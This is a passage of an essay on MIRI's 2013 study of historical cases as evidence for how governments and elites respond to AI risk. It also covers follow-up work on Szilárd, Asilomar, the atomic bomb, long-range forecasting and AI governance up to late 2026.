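In MIRI's February 2014 self-review, Muehlhauser conceded that the study had made only small steps. He also warned that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question about the future of AI, meaning evidence that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another.

To apply such a ratio, one converts a probability into odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. Someone who thinks a claim 50 per cent likely has odds of 1:1, which the evidence doubles to 2:1, or 67 per cent. Someone who starts at 20 per cent has odds of 1:4, which become 2:4, or 33 per cent. The evidence moves both people noticeably, but they end up disagreeing about whether the claim is more likely true than false. The second person would need another independent update of the same size to reach 50 per cent.

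Ten theses, at four years of full-time work each, would take roughly 80,000 hours, more than a thousand times the 60 hours at the top of the usual range for MIRI's in-depth posts. Researchers probably learn more from their first hours on a neglected question than from later ones, so the study need not be a thousand times weaker. But no one should expect more from it than a likelihood ratio well below two. A ratio of 1.2, for example, would move a person from 50 per cent to about 55.

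Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI should do less of this kind of original research itself. He planned to publish at least four interviews with experts a month in 2014, each of which took only a few hours of staff time. MIRI would also concentrate on explaining research it had already completed, and ask intelligent critics which objections most needed an answer. For larger projects, it would publish short descriptions of open questions for graduate students and help promote Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser kept listening to audiobooks on history and policy because he thought learning relevant facts improves one's intuitions. On LessWrong, he described this as continuing the study's "collection" stage without the "analysis".

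### What governments had done by December 2026

By late 2026 there was also direct evidence about how governments respond to advanced AI. *New York RAISE Act*, published by the trade publication The Paypers in November 2026, describes the main American state laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, the news site Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law.

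Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) does not list the United States or China among the signatories. The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc, 2026).

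This record supports the second step of Muehlhauser's argument for hope, that elites will take safety measures once they see signs of AI approaching. It does not establish the third step, that those measures will be enough. A developer can publish a poor safety framework, and an incident report may come too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. A declaration without the two leading AI powers does not resolve the race between them. Support for the second step is also qualified, because MIRI wanted to know what governments would do without special efforts by outsiders, and the signatories in Paris included civil-society groups such as LawZero and SaferAI.

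## What did the study influence, and how has the method developed?

Later work contains few direct references to the 2013 post. One is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, below a post about the self-governance of risky technologies. The commenter had "just stumbled upon" MIRI's post and thought both posts used the same method of working out what would make a past case relevant to AI, then looking briefly at several candidates. The commenter liked the approach and hoped to see more of it. The study seems to have been obscure, since even someone who followed this kind of research found it by accident.

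Most of the documented influence runs through people. MIRI's staff went on studying historical cases, and other researchers used some of what they produced.

Muehlhauser continued the study himself, informally, by posting a collection of audiobook passages on LessWrong. One passage, from Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, describes a way to score political speeches for nuance, partly by counting words such as "always" and "maybe". Such scores might help to answer Muehlhauser's June 2013 question about whether elites' decisions had improved over the past century.

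Another came from *Legacy of Ashes*, Tim Weiner's history of the CIA. It quotes a secret 1945 report that blamed the CIA's forerunner for the deaths of some 1,100 French troops on Elba. Weiner calls the report "a political murder weapon" and says J. Edgar Hoover, who despised that agency's director, had sharpened it. The report's list of failures therefore needs checking against other sources.

### A longer look at Szilárd

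MIRI published two much longer case studies in 2015, both by Katja Grace, a research assistant there. One was about Leó Szilárd, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in secret. MIRI had already used Szilárd in an early draft of a paper, as proof that people can sometimes reason usefully about the distant future. According to the draft, he had filed his patent in a way that kept the idea from the Nazis. Muehlhauser and Sinick discussed this draft in their emails for the planning study.

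MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) reports that Sinick did not consider the patent a good example of a nontrivial prediction. He thought that anything releasing so much energy was obviously dangerous, and that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis would obviously not want them to have it.

Grace investigated whether Szilárd had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the risk, and whether the episode held lessons for AI. The 72-page report draws on primary and secondary sources and two interviews. MIRI's *New report* on Szilárd summarises the conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and it is unclear which he intended.

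Szilárd had more success persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons released by fission. Several powers then started weapons programmes. Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, though it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

*Interview with Alex Wellerstein* explains why the patent is easy to misread. Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian, how Szilárd had expected it to help. Wellerstein replied that Szilárd did not think a patent would stop the Germans at all and wanted to interest the British authorities. He also pointed out that the patent was conditional, describing what would follow if some nuclear process took in one neutron and released more than one. Nobody knew of such a process in 1934. Szilárd wanted to begin his search with iridium,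 which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Physicists had some reason to think him a crank until the discovery of fission in late 1938.

The closer look showed that the forecast was more impressive than Sinick had thought, and the patent much less useful than MIRI's draft had claimed. Sinick was right that a chain reaction would obviously be dangerous, but he had passed over the harder question of whether one was possible.

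Wellerstein also described how officials responded to the letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. It led to a committee with a very modest research programme. In 1941 British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, but the committee's chairman did not share their report. A British emissary came to find out what had happened and persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, who took control of the work and accelerated it. Wellerstein doubted that the letter had much effect on when the bomb arrived, though he called this speculative.

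The president responded weakly to a warning from the most famous scientist in the world. Muehlhauser's argument for hope assumed that elites would act once they saw the signs, but in this case much depended on who received the information and whether they passed it on.

Lack of foresight was not the main problem after the war either. Bush had lobbied hard for international control of the bomb during the war, and in September 1945 he warned President Truman about a secret arms race. Even military men commonly favoured international control until relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

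### Asilomar and a new set of criteria

Grace's other case was one that Sinick had given up on after reading Wikipedia. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examined the February 1975 meeting at which scientists drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA research. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace interviewed two of the meeting's organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, as well as the geneticist George Church and Alexander Berger of GiveWell.

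Berger supplied a sceptic's view of AI safety. Grace asked him what made such efforts look unpromising, and drew six criteria from the conversation:

- The problem is unlike earlier ones.
- Highly credentialed scientists are not very concerned.
- The prediction is complicated, for instance more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- The response is of little use if the danger never appears.
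- The people responding get little feedback on whether their efforts are working.
- Action begins at least 15 years before the expected event.

Only novelty carries over directly from the six features of 2013, though early action is close to the need for work in advance. Personal incentives, global coordination and the size of the stakes are missing. The change makes sense because Grace was asking whether people who prepare early for a danger can succeed, while Sinick had asked whether governments would cope with one. Grace's question is closer to that of the planning study.

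Asilomar met only some of the criteria. The risks were complicated and fairly new, and scientists could not safely learn by releasing a dangerous organism. But three of the five organisers won Nobel prizes, one of them later that year, so eminent scientists were concerned. The dangers were also immediate. Baltimore recalled that participants spent little time on anything five or more years away because they were busy with experiments that were already possible.

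Grace judged success by asking separately whether the scientists' fears were correct, whether the fears were reasonable at the time, whether the precautions achieved their immediate aims, and whether those precautions would have worked against a real danger. Sinick's quick verdicts had rarely made these distinctions. The answers differ for Asilomar. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this. But researchers everywhere observed a voluntary moratorium before the conference, and laboratory safety improved after it.

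The last question is the hardest because a response that looks successful against moderate risks can be almost worthless against the kind of disaster that worried MIRI. Grace imagined that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the chance. The precautions would halve the problem if the organisms caused brief stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month.

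Asilomar is also weak evidence about governments, because scientists wrote the rules and the US National Institutes of Health adopted them as a condition of funding. The process may well have prevented regulation, and MIRI left open whether that was good for society.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), part of the same project, reused all six of Grace's criteria and looked for past efforts that fitted them. The aim was to learn whether successes of this kind are rare because such efforts usually fail or because people seldom make them. AI Impacts called Szilárd's secret patent "a reasonably good example". The apparent contradiction with Sinick arises because Sinick had asked whether the prediction was difficult, whereas AI Impacts asked whether the effort resembled work on AI safety.

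It is still uncertain whether the patent fits, because the first bomb came 11 years after it and AI Impacts had to guess that Szilárd expected a wait of 15 years or more. The other three examples were his later secrecy campaign, the letter to Roosevelt, and *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war. All four concern nuclear weapons, so together they provide little more evidence than a single case would. AI Impacts had not yet assessed whether any of them succeeded.

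### One bomb, five programmes

One of MIRI's readers had called the invention of the atomic bomb the best case to study, and the philosopher Toby Ord later studied it in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Ord thanked Grace, among others, for comments, which documents a link to a MIRI researcher but not to the 2013 study.

Ord chose the bomb because its developers knew from the start how important it would be, and because historians have studied it thoroughly. It was also something of a natural experiment, since all five major powers in the Second World War attempted it. Researchers can compare where each programme failed to help distinguish truly difficult obstacles from bad luck, which is hard to do with a single programme.

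He diagrammed everything a country needed to build a bomb, showing which steps were essential and which were alternatives, and rated the difficulty of each. He counted a step as easy if almost any major power could complete it within a year. The idea of a chain reaction was easy once scientists knew about fission, and secrecy about an idea is of little use once a published discovery has made it obvious. Only two people had thought of a chain reaction in the six years before news of fission spread in January 1939, but three more did so independently within about a week afterward.

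The diagram includes political commitment alongside the science and engineering. Germany and Britain quickly reached a moderate level of support, while the American programme spent three years in a badly run committee. It cost about $15 million in those years and about $1.8 billion in the next three, after the government had committed to it. Ord's account suggests that a government can neglect a technology for years and then move extremely fast.

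Comparing countries improves on reading one book about one crisis, but the five programmes were not independent. They all began from the same published physics, the British corrected a basic American error about how the bomb would work, and Soviet spies learned a great deal from both the British and American programmes.

Ord compared the history to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can reveal dangers and strategies that would otherwise go unnoticed, but he warned readers not to treat it as a map. He expected important differences, including the involvement of more companies. He also hoped there would be no comparable arms race, since the world was not on the brink of total war.

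### The Cold War and Iraq

By 2026 that hope looked doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the first to the American mafia wars of the 1950s and 1960s and the second to the nuclear arms race. He gives no criteria for choosing these parallels and calls the nuclear one "admittedly imperfect".

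He infers from them that the companies should agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and that the two governments should negotiate AI arms control. He compares America's present lead to its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He fears that China may act before the lead becomes decisive, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry.

Ferguson himself says that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until its strategic forces had caught up. Yet he thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He may be right, but this part of his proposal depends on the AI race differing from the nuclear arms race.

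Historical comparison had become an ordinary tool by then. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, includes historical case studies alongside theory, abstract models and wargames as ways to understand the problem. This resembles MIRI's method but is not evidence of its influence.

The same goes for an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a case on MIRI's list of subjects to investigate. Its author read a little, talked to AI systems and consulted one national security professional, so it is a shallow investigation, much like Sinick's. The author chose this case because parts of the story seemed surprisingly relevant to AI.

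In this account, several factions competed over foreign policy before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and none dominated. The attacks strengthened those who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, although Iraq had no part in them. Officials were thinking about larger future attacks, including biological ones, and they led public opinion more than they followed it. The author infers that an AI disaster well short of extinction could make extreme policies possible, including some only loosely related to the disaster, and that governments might carry them out badly.

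This complicates the argument for hope, because a visible warning may provoke a strong but wrong response. But the author noted that neither covid nor the Spanish flu had produced a comparable reaction, so a shock does not reliably have this effect. One reader proposed planning in advance how to govern AI after such a disaster. Another cited the State Department's plans for post-war Iraq as an example of why officials may not use the plans they have.

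### Learning from old forecasts

Muehlhauser returned to the subject of the planning study after joining Open Philanthropy. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) announced that he had begun investigating the record of long-range forecasting and planning, this time to inform philanthropy. He reported the results in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He looked for existing evaluations, considered scoring old forecasts himself, and commissioned a new study with a target of at least 400 forecasts. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from the record.

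Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which might mean thousands of users or billions. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so it was hard to tell whether someone who was right half the time had been well calibrated at 50 per cent confidence or overconfident at 90 per cent. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so a good score might only show that the questions were easy.

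"Handled well" is at least as vague as "wide access", so the same problems affect case studies of policy-makers. Muehlhauser also observed that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing forecasts that came true and pessimists listing failures. MIRI's draft had used Szilárd in this way.

Muehlhauser's last difficulty was that even the best research he knew of, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, might not apply to Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Tetlock used carefully worded questions about matters such as elections and economic growth, while Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their forecasts quickly and often about events with no clear precedent. Muehlhauser proposed that Open Philanthropy keep making forecasts with probabilities attached and wait to see how they turned out.

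### MIRI turns to policy-makers

In 2013 MIRI was cutting back its outreach to concentrate on mathematics. By 2024 it was putting policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical work on alignment. In its communications strategy that year, MIRI named policy-makers and their staff as its main audience. It wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and in the meantime to install an "off-switch", meaning the international controls and procedures they would need to halt dangerous work later.

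MIRI's reasoning resembles the 2013 discussion of incentives, though the strategy does not cite it. MIRI expects governments to pass strong enough laws if and only if policy-makers understand that misaligned, smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, including their own children. Sinick likewise thought fear of death would move people to act only if they believed the risk was large. The main difference is that MIRI no longer expects officials to reach that belief in time without help.

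MIRI's leaders still discuss historical precedents. In May 2026 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). The listed topics include lessons about restraining a technology from nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and the engineering of inheritable human genes. These cases are relevant to MIRI's interest in what governments can achieve once they have been persuaded to act.

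The nuclear precedents are awkward for MIRI. Ferguson counts about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors in the world today. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 per cent in 1996 to 8.6 per cent in 2022, which he blames partly on political overreaction to a few accidents. If he is right, governments have been able to hold back a technology, but they restricted nuclear power more than they should have and did too little to limit nuclear weapons.
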